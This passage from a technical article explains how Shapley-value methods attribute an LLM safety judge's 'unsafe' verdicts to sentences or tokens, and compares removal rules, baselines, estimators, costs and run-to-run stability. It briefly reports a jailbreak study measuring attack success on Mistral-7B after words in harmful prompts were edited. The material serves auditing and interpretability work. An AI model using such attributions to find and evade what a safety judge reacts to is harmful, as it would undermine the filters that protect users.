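| S1 and S2 merged | 0.92 for the pair, −0.02 for S3 | 0.90 |

When S1 and S3 are merged, S2 rises from 0.49 to 0.55, although neither its wording nor the judge has changed. The extra 0.06 comes from the joint interaction of all three sentences, which is +0.36 in this example. SHAP splits this interaction equally among the units. With three separate sentences, each gets 0.12, so S1 and S3 together get 0.24. With S1 and S3 merged, there are only two units, and each gets 0.18. Interactions between only two sentences don't contribute to the change. Whether or not S1 and S3 are merged, any interaction between them is credited entirely to them, and half of any interaction between S2 and one of them is credited to S2.

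Merging the two threats has the same 0.06 effect, but it matters more to the reader because it shrinks the disclaimer's attribution from −0.08 to −0.02. A developer checking whether disclaimers affect the judge's output might conclude that they hardly do.

Regrouping the same text can change which risk appears to contribute most to a score, as it did in Chen and Guo's main experiment. They asked GPT-5.2 to rate the risks described in companies' annual reports from 0 to 10, and treated the text under each risk heading as a unit. Wells Fargo's 2024 report scored 10. Under the bank's own seven headings, credit risk got 2.16, just behind the economy, interest rates and liquidity, which shared a heading and got 2.32. Chen and Guo then sorted the same text under six headings designed to suit any bank. The overall score stayed at 10, but credit risk rose to 3.18, well ahead of the rest. Most of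 this rise probably came from part of the section on the mortgage business, which had got 1.16 as a whole and was now partly counted as credit risk.

### Coarse-to-fine and hand-drawn groups

An explainer can avoid committing to a single unit size by starting with large units and splitting only the important ones. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces MExGen, which works this way. It scores paragraphs or sentences, divides a few of the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words, and scores the mixture again. Splitting the top two sentences of a ten-sentence response into four phrases each gives 16 units to score, compared with 40 if every sentence were split. MExGen finds the phrases by parsing each sentence's grammar, and users can exclude material such as punctuation and prompt templates.

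MExGen's second pass can miss important text if the first pass gives the paragraph containing it a low score. This may happen when a paragraph contains both a threat and an effective disclaimer, because their effects cancel. MExGen would then leave the paragraph whole, and the problem would be hard to notice because the finished explanation shows only a paragraph with a low score.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on summarisation and question answering. They removed the highest-scoring parts of the input, up to 20% of its tokens, and measured how much the model's output changed. All three versions of MExGen outperformed PartitionSHAP, which divides text into spans of tokens, on seven of the eight pairs of model and dataset. The two methods also calculate scores differently, so we can't tell from this result how much the choice of units helped.

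In their user study, 88 machine-learning practitioners at a technology company saw summaries whose source texts had either whole sentences or a mixture of sentences and phrases highlighted. More preferred the mixture (56%) than whole sentences (44%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Finer highlights may still be worth the extra queries when a developer is looking for a trigger word, but this study gives little reason to think readers want them by default.

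*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is an interactive tool that starts from words, sentences or paragraphs and lets the user make any phrase a separate unit. It then deletes units, collects ten answers to each edited text, and uses the share of answers that meet a chosen condition as the payoff. This design would need little change to work with a safety judge whose hard labels vary between runs.

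In one worked example, a user asked GPT-4o mini whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer. The restaurant served only steak tartare and the customer wouldn't eat raw meat, so the model correctly answered no. Sentence-level attributions pointed to the two sentences with these facts. The user then separated phrases such as "signature and only dish" to check that the model had picked up the important details, and the explanation's fidelity score rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

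The score measures how quickly removing the highest-ranked units changes the model's answer, or restoring them brings it back, relative to the share of words involved. Some of the rise is therefore expected with smaller units, because the test can remove the decisive words without their neighbours. Boyle and colleagues accept that such scores are questionable for groups of words and somewhat circular, since both the explanation and its test rely on editing the text.

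In the first stage of the user study, ten people used CafGa to make explanations. The six with machine-learning experience rated its ease of use at 5.0 out of 7 on average, and the four novices rated it at 3.0, but both groups found it helpful for understanding the model. In the second stage, four experts compared these explanations with automatic ones from MExGen and PartitionSHAP. They chose the human-made explanation as the most helpful of the three 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%.

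Only four people judged which explanation best informed them about the model's logic, and they had no independent record of that logic to check the explanations against. People will tend to favour an explanation that divides the text as they would, whether or not it is more accurate.

Drawing the groups by hand also lets the user influence the result. An operator who wanted the first threat to look less important could merge it with the disclaimer, and the pair would get 0.35, against 0.55 for the second threat. In an audit, it is safer to set the units by a fixed rule, such as one sentence per unit, before anyone has seen an attribution, though a developer who is only exploring can regroup freely.

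### What the judge reads after a removal

Suppose a response contains the sentence "I will find you and hurt you", and the explainer wants to remove "hurt". It has several options.

| Removal rule | What the judge reads |
|---|---|
| Deletion | I will find you and you. |
| Mask token | I will find you and ▢ you. |
| Neutral replacement | I will find you and call you. |
| Sampled replacement | I will find you and help you. / I will find you and kill you. / I will find you and thank you. |

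Deletion is the simplest way to remove a unit of text, and both MExGen and CafGa use it. Deleting sentences is much less disruptive than deleting words, because the remaining sentences are still grammatical. It can still leave unresolved references, such as an "it" whose noun was in the deleted sentence.

The box in the table stands for a mask token, a special symbol that marks a gap. Some text classifiers are built on models trained to fill in masked words, so the symbol at least appeared often in their training. Guard models that generate text from left to right usually aren't trained to treat it as a gap, and may process it as a few strange characters. Padding tokens, which fill unused space when a model processes several texts at once, are even less practical here. A developer who runs the judge can insert them, but someone using a hosted judge can generally send only text.

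With neutral replacement, each unit has a fixed stand-in. The payoff for a coalition $T$ is then

$$v(T) = f(x_T,\, x'_{N \setminus T})$$

where $f$ is the number read from the judge, $x_T$ is the original text of the units in $T$, and $x'_{N \setminus T}$ is the replacement text for the others. Chen and Guo use this version, called the baseline Shapley value. In the FinBERT example, they replaced "earnings" with "financial statement" and "strong" with nothing. The 0.05 for "earnings" therefore means that FinBERT finds the word barely more positive than "financial statement". It doesn't tell us how FinBERT would react if the word were simply absent.

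Chen and Guo prove several properties of these values, including that a unit's attribution can't be negative if the unit scores at least as high as its replacement in every context. The proof works for any replacement, so it doesn't help us choose one.

Sampled replacement uses a language model to fill the gap several times and averages the judge's outputs. This method is the closest to Lundberg and Lee's definition of the payoff as the expected output given the known units. Using ten fills per coalition takes ten times as many queries as using one. The results also depend on what the surrounding text suggests. If "hurt" is removed after "I will find you and", the language model will often fill in another threat, so the payoff stays high and "hurt" gets a low attribution. Conversely, the judge may ignore an opening sentence such as "Here is what I'll do to you", but the sentence will still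 get a positive attribution because it makes the language model fill the gaps around it with threats.

All four rules produce genuine Shapley values. The uniqueness theorem guarantees a single set of attributions only for a given payoff function, and each removal rule creates a different payoff function from the same judge, so the four rules can give different attributions. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) makes the general point that Shapley values differ in how they use the model, its training data and the context of the explanation. Some of the methods it discusses retrain the model on every subset of the features, which someone with output-only access can't do. Others keep the model fixed and average its output over possible values of the missing features, either taking account of the known features or drawing each missing one independently.

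### Whether careful replacement helps

Amara and colleagues argue that deleting words breaks the grammar of a prompt and can make a language model's answers erratic. They test three versions of ConceptX. One deletes words, one replaces them with neutral alternatives written by GPT-4o mini, and one replaces them with antonyms. ConceptX explains a chatbot's answers, so it measures how similar in meaning each new answer is to a target, usually the original answer. They mainly compare it with Horovicz and Goldshmidt's TokenSHAP, which treats every token as a unit and deletes it.

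In the first test, the researchers kept only the highest-scoring words in ordinary prompts, replaced the rest with ellipses, and measured how similar the chatbot's new answer was to its original. ConceptX matched or beat TokenSHAP on all three chatbots, with the clearest advantage when more than about half the words remained.

A second test added "You are a woman" or "You are a man" to 240 instructions that tend to produce stereotyped answers, and recorded where each method ranked the gender word. ConceptX put it in the top two in more than half of cases, while TokenSHAP did so in under 10%. But ConceptX had an advantage because it ranks only content words, which left fewer words for the gender word to outrank.

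The third test removed each method's top word from film reviews and used a separate classifier to measure the change in sentiment. The methods were close on Mistral-7B, where the best version of ConceptX moved the classifier's probability by 0.25 and TokenSHAP by 0.24. On Gemma-3-4B, TokenSHAP was ahead, 0.33 to 0.30. Amara and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's reliance on words such as "not" and "without", which ConceptX can't select.

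The test most relevant to safety used 1,113 prompts designed to get harmful answers from Mistral-7B. Each method chose one word in the prompt, and the researchers either deleted it or replaced it with an antonym. A guard model, MD-Judge, then labelled the new answers. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded after each edit. Without any edit, 46.3% succeeded.

| How the word was chosen | Word deleted | Word replaced with antonym |
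|---|---|---|
| At random | 38.3% | 34.8% |
| TokenSHAP | 31.2% | 34.3% |
| ConceptX, deletion | 24.2% | 30.8% |
| ConceptX, neutral replacement | 28.1% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to pick a word | 23.3% | 27.8% |

The deletion version of ConceptX removes words the same way TokenSHAP does, so its lead over TokenSHAP probably comes mostly from its choice of units. Neutral replacement did worse than deletion when the test deleted the chosen word, and about the same when the test replaced it with an antonym. This suggests each removal rule is best at predicting the effect of its own kind of edit. Deletion is therefore the better choice for a developer who wants to know how cutting a sentence would change the judgement, even if the resulting text is less fluent.

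Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tried using the language model BERT to fill gaps with words that fitted the sentence. They found no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string.

None of these experiments explained a safety judge. The attributions explained Mistral's answers, and MD-Judge only measured the outcome in the jailbreak test. Still, the evidence suggests that elaborate replacements aren't worth the extra effort by default. For sentence units, deletion is a sensible first choice, and repeating the calculation with a different removal rule can show whether the same sentences still rank highest.

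### The baseline

The removal rule also determines what text the judge receives when every unit is removed, and the judge's output for that text affects every attribution. Suppose the judge in the three-sentence example returned 0.30 instead of 0.02 for both the empty text and the disclaimer alone, with its other scores unchanged. The full response still scores 0.92, but each threat's attribution falls from 0.49 to 0.35. The disclaimer's stays at −0.08, and the attributions now sum to 0.62 instead of 0.90. A reader comparing the two explanations might think the second judge is less sensitive to threats, even though both judges give the same score to any given text that contains one.

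The judge may also give an odd score to the empty text alone. If only that score changes to 0.30, the threats get 0.40 each and the disclaimer gets −0.17, so the disclaimer looks twice as protective as before. The formula gives the empty coalition a weight of $1/n$ in each attribution, so an increase of 0.28 in the baseline lowers all three values by 0.28/3, or about 0.09. This can't change the ranking of the sentences, but it can make a small positive attribution negative. With 30 units, the same increase would shift each value by less than 0.01.

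A neutral replacement for the empty text is hard to find when the judge also sees the prompt. After a request for bomb-making instructions, "Sure" reads as agreement, and a judge may flag it even if nothing harmful follows. "I can't help with that" is a refusal and will probably score lower than the empty text. A few candidate baselines are worth testing on the judge before the rest of the calculation, and the chosen baseline's score is worth publishing with the attributions.

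The baseline can also be an earlier version of the text, so that the SHAP values measure the effect of changes between the versions. For the shoe company Crocs, Chen and Guo used the 2020 annual report as the baseline for the 2021 report and had GPT-5.2 score the change in risk. Financial and accounting risks contributed 2.80, which Chen and Guo link to debt from an acquisition. Risks related to the economy contributed −0.70 because the pandemic had eased. With an empty baseline, a section that describes only risks should hardly ever get a negative value. The section on economic risks got one here because it was compared with an earlier, more worrying version.

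A chatbot developer could similarly use the old response as the baseline when a response that used to pass starts being blocked. The attributions then show which changes raised the judge's score. This works only if the two responses can be matched sentence by sentence, which is realistic for an edited template but less so for two answers generated from scratch.

### Unnatural text

Most coalitions produce texts that nobody would write. These texts are out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ from the judge's training data. The judge still scores them, and SHAP treats those scores like any others. For example, if only the words "mix", "fuse" and "bomb" remain from a news report about an arrest, the judge may score them as a request for instructions or an attempt to get past a filter. SHAP will then use this score to explain the verdict on the news report.

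In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), Hase and colleagues argue that edited inputs should resemble the model's training data. They base this on "social alignment", Jacovi and Goldberg's idea about whether an explanation means what people take it to mean. A reviewer who sees a high attribution for a sentence will assume that the judge learned something about sentences like it. That assumption is wrong if the attribution comes mainly from the judge's reactions to fragments it never saw in training, even though the arithmetic is correct. Deletion tests, which check an explanation by removing its top-ranked units, have the same problem.

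The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight. In a response of 150 words, half of the weight in each word's attribution therefore goes to comparisons between texts that are missing at least half of the words, and these texts usually don't read like something a person could have written. Using sentences as units doesn't change the weights, but a text missing half of its sentences usually still reads like human writing.

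MExGen reduces the problem by limiting how many units it removes at once, which keeps the edited texts close to the original. Its version of SHAP averages only over the coalitions within that limit. If it never removed more than two of the three example sentences, it would not query the empty text and would give each threat 0.295 and the disclaimer −0.12. These values no longer depend on the baseline, but they sum to 0.47, about half of the change from the baseline to the full response. The missing part is mostly the effect of going from no threats to one, which leave-one-out also misses.

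Someone who trains a judge can add texts with missing parts to its training data so that it learns to handle them. With output-only access, the best available precaution is to run a control by removing units from harmless responses of similar length, using the same rule, and having the judge score them. If the scores stay near zero, the removals themselves are probably not raising the judge's scores. If harmless responses score 0.02 when intact and 0.25 with half of their words missing, an attribution of 0.10 for a word in a blocked response could easily be a result of the removals.

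## Estimating the values within a budget of queries

Computing exact Shapley values for a 20-sentence response would require 1,048,576 calls to the judge, which would take 29 hours at a tenth of a second each. A 300-token response has about 2 × 10^90 coalitions of tokens, so the explainer can only estimate the Shapley values.

### Sampling orders

The simplest estimator follows the definition of the Shapley value, but uses a random sample of orders instead of all of them. The explainer calls the judge after adding each unit, records the change in the payoff, and averages each unit's changes over the sampled orders. Every order starts with the same empty text and ends with the same full text, so each new order requires $n-1$ calls.

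The accuracy depends on how much a unit's effect varies between orders. In the three-sentence example, the first threat, S1, raises the probability of "unsafe" by 0.88 in two of the six orders, by 0.22 in another two, by 0.68 in one of the remaining orders and by 0.06 in the other. The mean is 0.49 and the standard deviation is 0.33. After $m$ random orders, the standard error is $0.33/\sqrt{m}$, so reaching a standard error of 0.02 takes about 280 orders. Halving it to 0.01 takes four times as many. The disclaimer's effect varies less, with a standard deviation of 0.09, and 19 orders are enough for a standard error of 0.02.

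Sampling would be a poor way to explain this example, because 8 calls give the exact values. Sampling 280 orders would take 562 calls if the explainer didn't reuse any answers for the partial texts, and would still leave some error. The R package *kernelshap* computes exact values by default for up to eight features. For a judge, the cut-off can be a little higher. The KernelSHAP estimator in the SHAP library has a default budget of $2n + 2{,}048$ calls, enough to cover every coalition of up to 11 units.

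Following each random order with its reverse makes sampling much more efficient. If S1 comes early in one order, it comes late in the other, so large and small changes tend to cancel out. In the example, S1's average change over a pair of orders is 0.55, 0.55 or 0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so 18 pairs, or 36 orders, give the same standard error as 280 independent orders. The interaction between S1 and any one other sentence affects S1's change in exactly one order of each pair, so it adds no noise. The remaining noise comes from the joint interaction of all three sentences.

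The standard error doesn't depend directly on the number of coalitions, so sampling is feasible for long texts. If S1 were part of a 20-sentence response and its effect varied just as much, 280 orders would still give a standard error of 0.02 and would take 5,322 calls instead of about a million. Token attributions are harder to estimate because they are smaller. If 300 tokens share a total of 0.90, the average attribution is 0.003, and an error of 0.02 would be much larger than most of them.

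### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in their 2017 paper, estimates all the attributions together with a weighted linear regression. It models the payoff as the baseline plus a fixed amount for each unit that is present, then chooses the amounts that best fit the judge's outputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the weight of a coalition $T$ as

$$\pi(T) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|T|}\,|T|\,(n-|T|)}$$

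The weight is infinite for the empty and full texts, so KernelSHAP requires the model to match the baseline exactly and the attributions to add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. If the regression includes every coalition, it gives exactly the Shapley values.

We can check this by hand for the three sentences, because each of the six partial coalitions has the same weight, 1/3. Adding S1 alone raises the probability by 0.88, and removing it from the full response lowers the probability by 0.22. Averaging these two estimates of S1's attribution gives 0.55. The averages for S2 and the disclaimer are 0.55 and −0.02. The three averages sum to 1.08, but under the constraint they must sum to 0.90, so the regression subtracts 0.06 from each. The results are 0.49, 0.49 and −0.08, which match the Shapley values from the original example.

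For longer texts, KernelSHAP samples coalitions. As *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) describes, it first draws a size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/(s(n-s))$ and then picks a random coalition of that size. In a 20-sentence response, about 30% of the draws keep or remove only one sentence, and 3% keep exactly ten. Many implementations instead evaluate all of the very small and very large coalitions. For 20 sentences, this takes 40 calls for the coalitions that keep or remove one sentence, and 380 for those that keep or remove two. The default budget of 2,088 calls covers both groups and leaves most of the budget for sampling the rest.

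For 300 tokens, the default allows 2,648 calls, or about 9 per attribution, compared with 104 per attribution for 20 sentences. Keeping each token on its own and removing each token on its own takes 600 of those calls. A developer might not notice that the estimates are poor, because the constraint makes them add up correctly even when the individual values are far off. One warning sign is that a second run with a different seed ranks the tokens differently.

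It isn't obvious whether KernelSHAP or sampled orders make better use of the calls. *Shapley Values* (2025) compared them on an example with ten features. A pair of sampled orders gave more precise estimates than a pair of KernelSHAP coalitions, but took 20 calls instead of 2. The paper recommends KernelSHAP when calls to the model are the main constraint.

*Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) reports results on text that favour sampled orders. The paper explains BERT classifiers token by token and uses 25 sampled orders per text as the reference. On Yelp reviews, two sampled orders had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the reference, about the same as KernelSHAP with 2,000 coalitions (0.51). Two orders take no more than about 1,000 calls, because BERT reads at most 512 tokens.

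On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, five orders reached 0.55 and KernelSHAP with 2,000 coalitions reached 0.60, but five orders take only about 200 calls for a 40-token pair. The exact values were infeasible to compute, so the reference was itself an estimate. I still expect paired orders to be a good choice for a long response, especially since their standard errors are easy to calculate from the recorded changes.

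### Newer estimators

Several recent methods get more accuracy from the same number of calls. The simplest improvement to KernelSHAP is paired sampling, which evaluates each coalition together with its complement, the units it leaves out. This works because Shapley values depend only on the difference between the payoffs in each pair. In the example, the judge scores "S1 alone" 0.90 and "S2 and S3" 0.70. If it scored both 0.05 higher, no attribution would change.

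Another approach replaces the linear model. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms, so the model can represent two threats that are redundant with each other. In its experiments, it was more accurate than KernelSHAP and sampled orders. OddSHAP, which Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) describe in *ShapleyOG*, combines this idea with paired sampling. It fits only the part of the payoff that affects the Shapley values, so it can use a more detailed model on the same budget.

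These methods fix how they sample before the judge answers any queries. *ShaplEIG* (2026) instead chooses each coalition based on the previous answers. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the payoff of every untested coalition and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then evaluates the coalition expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. For a response with one threat and nineteen harmless sentences, such a method could learn to focus on coalitions that show how the threat interacts with the other sentences.

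The drawback is the time spent choosing which calls to make. ShaplEIG refits its model after every call, so an estimate can take hours or days. ShapleyOG works with complementary pairs and refits less often, which reduced this overhead by a factor of up to 1,634. Rundel and colleagues found that ShapleyOG was, on average, more accurate than the best non-adaptive methods in the same total time when each call took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand calls were enough.

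Many judges are at least that slow. But an adaptive method must wait for the judge's outputs before choosing its next texts, whereas KernelSHAP can send all its texts at once. If a hosted judge accepts many requests in parallel, KernelSHAP could finish sooner, although the adaptive method might still cost less.

Smaller refinements may not be worth the trouble. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) changes KernelSHAP so that it never draws the same coalition twice. Its results were similar to those of the R package shapr, which allows repeats. The paper's methods for estimating the variance are arguably more useful, because a standard error is harder to get from KernelSHAP than from sampled orders.

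### PartitionSHAP and Owen values

PartitionSHAP saves calls by restricting the orders it considers. It uses a fixed tree that splits the response into two spans, then keeps splitting each span in two until only single units remain. At the top of the tree, it treats the two spans as the only units and calculates their Shapley values. It then divides each span's value between the span's two parts, averaging over cases where the other span is present and where it is absent.

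The SHAP documentation calls the results Owen values, which average a unit's contribution over only those orders that keep each group of units together. A contributor to the library points out on GitHub that, for a tree with several levels, the result is strictly called the Winter value, which applies the same idea at each level. The values within a span add up to that span's Shapley value, and *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) uses this property to explain groups and their members consistently.

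The choice of tree affects the attributions, even when PartitionSHAP calculates them exactly. The three sentences can be grouped into a tree of neighbouring spans in two ways.

| Method | S1 (threat) | S2 (threat) | S3 (disclaimer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.49 | 0.49 | −0.08 |
| Owen values, S1 and S2 grouped | 0.46 | 0.46 | −0.02 |
| Owen values, S2 and S3 grouped | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.11 |

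The two threats are interchangeable to the judge, but S1 gets more credit in the last row because S2 shares a span with the disclaimer. The disclaimer's value there is five times its value in the row above. Anyone reporting Owen values should therefore publish the tree, and an auditor shouldn't describe them simply as Shapley values.

With three sentences, either tree still requires all eight coalitions, but a balanced tree saves calls on longer texts. At each split, PartitionSHAP makes two calls for every combination of outside spans it considers, and the number of combinations doubles with each level of the tree. A balanced tree therefore takes 300 calls for 20 sentences, compared with about a million for exact Shapley values. For 300 tokens, it takes about 66,000 calls. A tree that splits off one sentence at a time saves nothing, because PartitionSHAP tests every coalition.

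The explainer can also cap the number of calls to the judge. PartitionSHAP then splits the span with the highest total attribution first, as Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) explain in *ShapBPT*. When the budget runs out, it leaves the remaining credit on whole spans. According to SHAP's *Partition explainer* notebook, this is reasonable for text, where a reader can make sense of a highlighted passage. But like MExGen, PartitionSHAP can overlook a threat that shares a span with an effective disclaimer.

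A tree that matches the content should need fewer splits. Rashid and colleagues tested this on images, where PartitionSHAP normally halves rectangles regardless of their content. They built a tree from regions of similar colour instead, and it located the relevant objects with fewer calls. For a chatbot's response, the natural equivalent is to split at paragraph and sentence boundaries, so that the tree doesn't separate the two halves of a threat until the last few levels.

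### Explaining without new calls to the judge

A company that wants to explain thousands of verdicts can make its calls to the judge in advance by training an amortised model, which learns from existing explanations to predict the attributions for a new text directly. Yang and colleagues built one by calculating reference attributions with 25 sampled orders per text and training a BERT model to reproduce them. It explained a new review in under 50 milliseconds, about 60 times faster than KernelSHAP with 200 samples, which took 3.47 seconds.

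The amortised model's predictions had a rank correlation with the reference of 0.61 on Yelp and 0.42 on MNLI. KernelSHAP with 200 samples was slower and less accurate, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.35. KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples was more accurate than both, with 0.70 and 0.74.

The explainer can also refine a prediction with a few sampled orders. On Yelp, adding two orders raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.64, compared with 0.52 for two orders without the prediction. With five orders, starting from the prediction made little difference (0.71 with it, 0.69 without).

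An amortised model assumes that similar words matter in similar ways across texts. This is plausible for film or restaurant reviews, where "terrible" is nearly always negative. It may be less true for a safety judge, which has to distinguish instructions for making a bomb from a news report about one. The model also learns from one particular judge's outputs, so it can become out of date when that judge is upgraded, without any visible error. About 5,000 training texts were enough for good results on Yelp, but producing reference values for 5,000 responses of 300 tokens would take around 37 million calls to the judge.

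A cheaper option is to explain a small language model as a proxy for the expensive one, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) do in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*. They first test the proxy on up to 50 texts from the same task. Its explanations must predict the expensive model's answers to edited texts at least 90% as well as the expensive model's own explanations do. For each new text, they then check whether both models give the same answer. If so, they run LIME (another perturbation-based method) or KernelSHAP on the proxy, with 1,000 edited texts per explanation. If not, they explain the expensive model directly.

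When the initial test approved a proxy, the approval was correct 98.9% of the time on average. Liu and colleagues report that proxies reduced the cost of explaining GPT-4o by an average of 90.5%, but this average matches their figures for proxies that run locally and count as free. With the best paid proxies, their results work out at about 87%. The savings were smallest on multiple-choice exam questions, at about 79%.

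The check on each new text is fairly weak for a safety judge with only two labels, because two judges may both flag a response, one for a threat and the other for a swear word. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, found a similar problem when they trained models to imitate Amazon's product rankings. Two of the models were both 69% accurate, but SHAP gave their features different importance. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they did not test a procedure that first screens the explanations. Before relying on a proxy to explain a blocked response, it would be sensible to send perhaps 50 of the edited texts to both the proxy and the real judge and compare the scores.

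Rule of Thumb is designed for auditors who have a log of past texts and verdicts but can't send the judge anything new. It fits one additive model to the whole log, randomly hiding parts of each text during training so that the model learns to predict the verdict from what remains. A unit's importance is how much knowing about it should change the predicted verdict.

In a test on court judgments, run without a graphics processor, the first explanation took 1,160 seconds because it included the training, and each later one took less than a tenth of a millisecond. SHAP took 1,320 seconds per explanation.

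Unlike Shapley values, these scores measure how well a phrase predicts the judge's verdict, not how much it affects the verdict. Suppose a chatbot often opens harmful answers with "As you requested", and the judge ignores the phrase. Rule of Thumb could still give the phrase a high score, because it helps to predict an "unsafe" verdict. Deleting it wouldn't change the verdict, so its Shapley value would be zero. Rawal and colleagues acknowledge this distinction and see predictiveness as an advantage for audits, since it doesn't rely on the judge's reactions to unnatural texts. But a developer deciding what to edit needs to know how an edit would affect the verdict.

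To resist attacks, some judges already classify many copies of a text, each with random words masked, and take a majority vote. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) reuses these results to score words without further calls to the judge. A word's score is the share of the copies containing it that received the final label, divided by the number of words. With 500 or 1,000 copies already classified, this takes about 0.03 seconds.

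Wang and Jia prove that the scores rank the words in the same order as the Shapley values of the whole voting system, but the scores themselves are quite different. Suppose a judge of this kind classifies copies of the three-sentence response, each with one sentence removed, and labels them "unsafe" at the rates in the original example. Each threat gets 0.28 and the disclaimer gets 0.23. The disclaimer still ranks last, but its score is no longer negative because this method never produces negative scores, so a reviewer could easily conclude that the disclaimer made the response look more dangerous.

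The method also needs the labels of the individual copies. The judge's operator has them, but a customer who sees only the final vote can't use the method.

### Calls and cost

The table compares the methods on one response of 20 sentences and 300 tokens. It assumes that each call has 1,000 input tokens, mostly the judge's instructions, and a one-word answer. The price is US$2.50 per million input tokens, which Liu and colleagues list for GPT-4o. GPT-4o is an older model, so the costs are mainly useful for comparing methods. The proxy row uses their price for Qwen 2.5 7B, US$0.07 per million.

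| Method | Calls, 20 sentences | Cost (dollars) | Calls, 300 tokens | Cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 | 2,621 | 2 × 10^90 | impossible |
| Leave-one-out | 21 | 0.05 | 301 | 0.75 |
| 25 sampled orders | 477 | 1.19 | 7,477 | 18.69 |
| 280 sampled orders | 5,322 | 13.31 | 83,722 | 209.31 |
| KernelSHAP, default budget | 2,088 | 5.22 | 2,648 | 6.62 |
| PartitionSHAP, full balanced tree | 300 | 0.75 | 66,220 | 165.55 |
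| PartitionSHAP, at most 500 calls | 300 | 0.75 | 500 | 1.25 |
| KernelSHAP on a proxy, after screening | 2,088 to the proxy, 1 to the judge | 0.15 | 2,648 to the proxy, 1 to the judge | 0.19 |
| Amortised model, after training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule of Thumb, with an existing log | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EnsembleSHAP, for a judge that already votes | 0 extra | 0 | 0 extra | 0 |

Screening a proxy on 50 responses with KernelSHAP's default budget would add about 260 dollars for sentences or 330 for tokens. Training an amortised model on 5,000 responses would cost about 6,000 dollars for sentences and 93,000 for tokens, so it only saves money if many thousands of the judge's verdicts need explaining.

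KernelSHAP costs only 27% more for tokens than for sentences because its default budget barely grows, which also makes the token estimates much less accurate. If the judge samples its labels, the table's costs for calling it must also be multiplied by the number of verdicts per coalition. Ten verdicts for each of KernelSHAP's 2,088 coalitions would bring the cost of explaining 20 sentences to about $52.

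## Testing whether the explanation repeats

KernelSHAP can identify different sentences as the main reasons for a verdict when it is run twice on the same response. A reviewer who sees only one run can't tell whether the explanation would repeat. Running the explainer again is the simplest check, as long as the reviewer knows what changed between the runs.

### Five sources of change

| What changes | What to hold fixed | Why the attributions may differ |
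|---|---|---|
| The estimator's seed | Text, judge, replacement text | The explainer samples different coalitions or orders |
| The filler or background sample | Text, judge, coalitions | Removed units get different stand-ins |
| The judge's own randomness | Text, coalitions, replacement text | The judge gives the same text a different verdict |
| A small edit to the text | Judge, all of the explainer's settings | The judge may react to the edit |
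| A retrained or updated judge | Text, coalitions, replacement text | The new judge may rely on other parts of the text |

The first three are noise, but the last two may be real changes in what drives the verdict. If they are, a good explanation should change too.

In *Shaping Up SHAP*, Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023) use "stability" to mean getting the same explanation under identical conditions, and "robustness" to mean getting similar explanations for similar inputs. They point out that robustness requires stability. If the attributions vary under identical conditions, comparing them before and after an edit can't show what the edit did.

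Some setups remove a source of variation. Exact calculation uses no random seed, deleting sentences requires no filler text, and a judge that returns a fixed probability for each input adds no noise. With all three, the explanation of a ten-sentence response should be identical on every run. If it isn't, either the judge's output varies for the same input or its operator has updated it.

### Repeat runs on text

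Yang and colleagues made the first clear measurement on text, in the study of BERT classifiers that also introduced the amortised model. They explained 500 Yelp reviews and 500 MNLI sentence pairs, token by token, with five seeds each. For every pair of runs, they calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, and counted how many of the top five tokens the runs shared.

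| Method | Yelp: rank correlation | Yelp: shared top five | Yelp: seconds per text | MNLI: rank correlation | MNLI: shared top five | MNLI: seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.43 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.3 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 2 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33 | 0.52 | 3.19 | 20 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123 | 0.76 | 4.08 | 89 |
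| 25 sampled orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 184 | 0.75 | 3.54 | 128 |

With 200 samples, a common setting in the literature, two explanations of the same review shared about one of their top five words. Yang and colleagues treat a correlation above 0.40 as acceptable, and KernelSHAP needed thousands of samples to get near that on Yelp. That standard is generous, since at a correlation of 0.37 about half of the top five words still changed from run to run.

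Which method was best on Yelp also depends on the measure. Sampled orders had the higher rank correlation, but KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples repeated its top five tokens more often. Rank correlation covers every token, including dozens that barely affect the classifier, while a reader usually looks only at the top few.

A high rank correlation can mislead too. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared the SHAP rankings of different models that predict how goods will travel. The correlations between models were 0.83 to 0.98, because most of the 47 features hardly mattered in any of the models. Their top-five lists had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.44. Jaccard similarity is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. Reporting one measure of the whole ranking and one of the top features helps avoid this problem.

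Mean squared error, the average squared difference between two runs' attributions, is a poor substitute for either. On Yelp, KernelSHAP with 25 samples had an error that rounded to 0.00, although the two runs' rankings were almost unrelated. With 200 samples, the rankings agreed slightly better, but the error rose to 0.82.

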